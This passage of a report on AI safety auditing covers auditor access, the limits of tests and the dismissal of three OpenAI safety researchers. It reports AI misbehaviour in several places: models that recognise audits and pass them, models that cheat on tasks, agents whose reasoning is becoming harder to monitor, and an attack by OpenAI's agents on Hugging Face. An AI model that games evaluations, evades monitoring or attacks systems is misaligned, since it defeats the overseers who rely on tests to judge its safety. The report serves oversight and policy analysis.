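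| METR's voluntary work | The developer grants access; METR takes no fee but gets free computing | Some unreleased models | METR publishes its findings |

The bill also lets developers restrict how auditors use this access, for example by making them read documents on site during the yearly audit. A rule against taking notes might protect trade secrets, but it would make critical findings harder to support later.

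Even with perfect access and independence, an auditor can't be more reliable than its tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very hard to draw conclusions from test results beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that broader tests, such as those of several AI agents working together, add sources of variation to the result. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to test them when the models think nobody is watching.

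Test awareness raises the false-pass rate even when the auditor is honest. In the running example, suppose unsafe models recognise 30 per cent of audits and always pass those. The strict auditor's false-pass rate rises from 15 to about 41 per cent, and the regulator's belief after a favourable self-report and a pass falls from 0.93 to 0.84, which is too low for approval. Fining the auditor wouldn't help, since it accurately reported what it saw.

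The evaluators still see value in their work. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, called evaluation results some of the best available evidence about safety. Mallen also sees fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they don't do so to pursue a long-term goal beyond it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on people inside the company who know where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of the three had worked on the company's investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the attack before the dismissals.

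Balesni and Korbak said OpenAI had linked their dismissals to contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang warned that staff who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could now expect the same treatment.

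OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and remained committed to placing assessors inside the company.

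The two accounts partly overlap. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report citing people familiar with the matter, who said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further. The main disagreement is therefore about whether the researchers broke the rules and whether that was the real reason for dismissing them. OpenAI has not published the evidence that might settle this, and says it generally keeps such matters private. thezvi, who is critical of OpenAI, reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but those outsiders had not seen the evidence.

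OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what leaves the company, and a developer that fears leaks will give auditors less access. But employees who can't tell what their colleagues did wrong may avoid talking to auditors. Suppose an auditor detects a false report 40 per cent of the time alone and 80 per cent of the time with help from an employee who knows the system. If employees help in 90 per cent of cases, the chance of detection, q, is 76 per cent, and a penalty of about 32 deters a lie worth 100. If they help in only 30 per cent of cases, q falls to 52 per cent and the penalty has to be about 92. Written rules on what staff may tell an auditor, agreed before the audit starts, would protect the company's secrets without discouraging this help.
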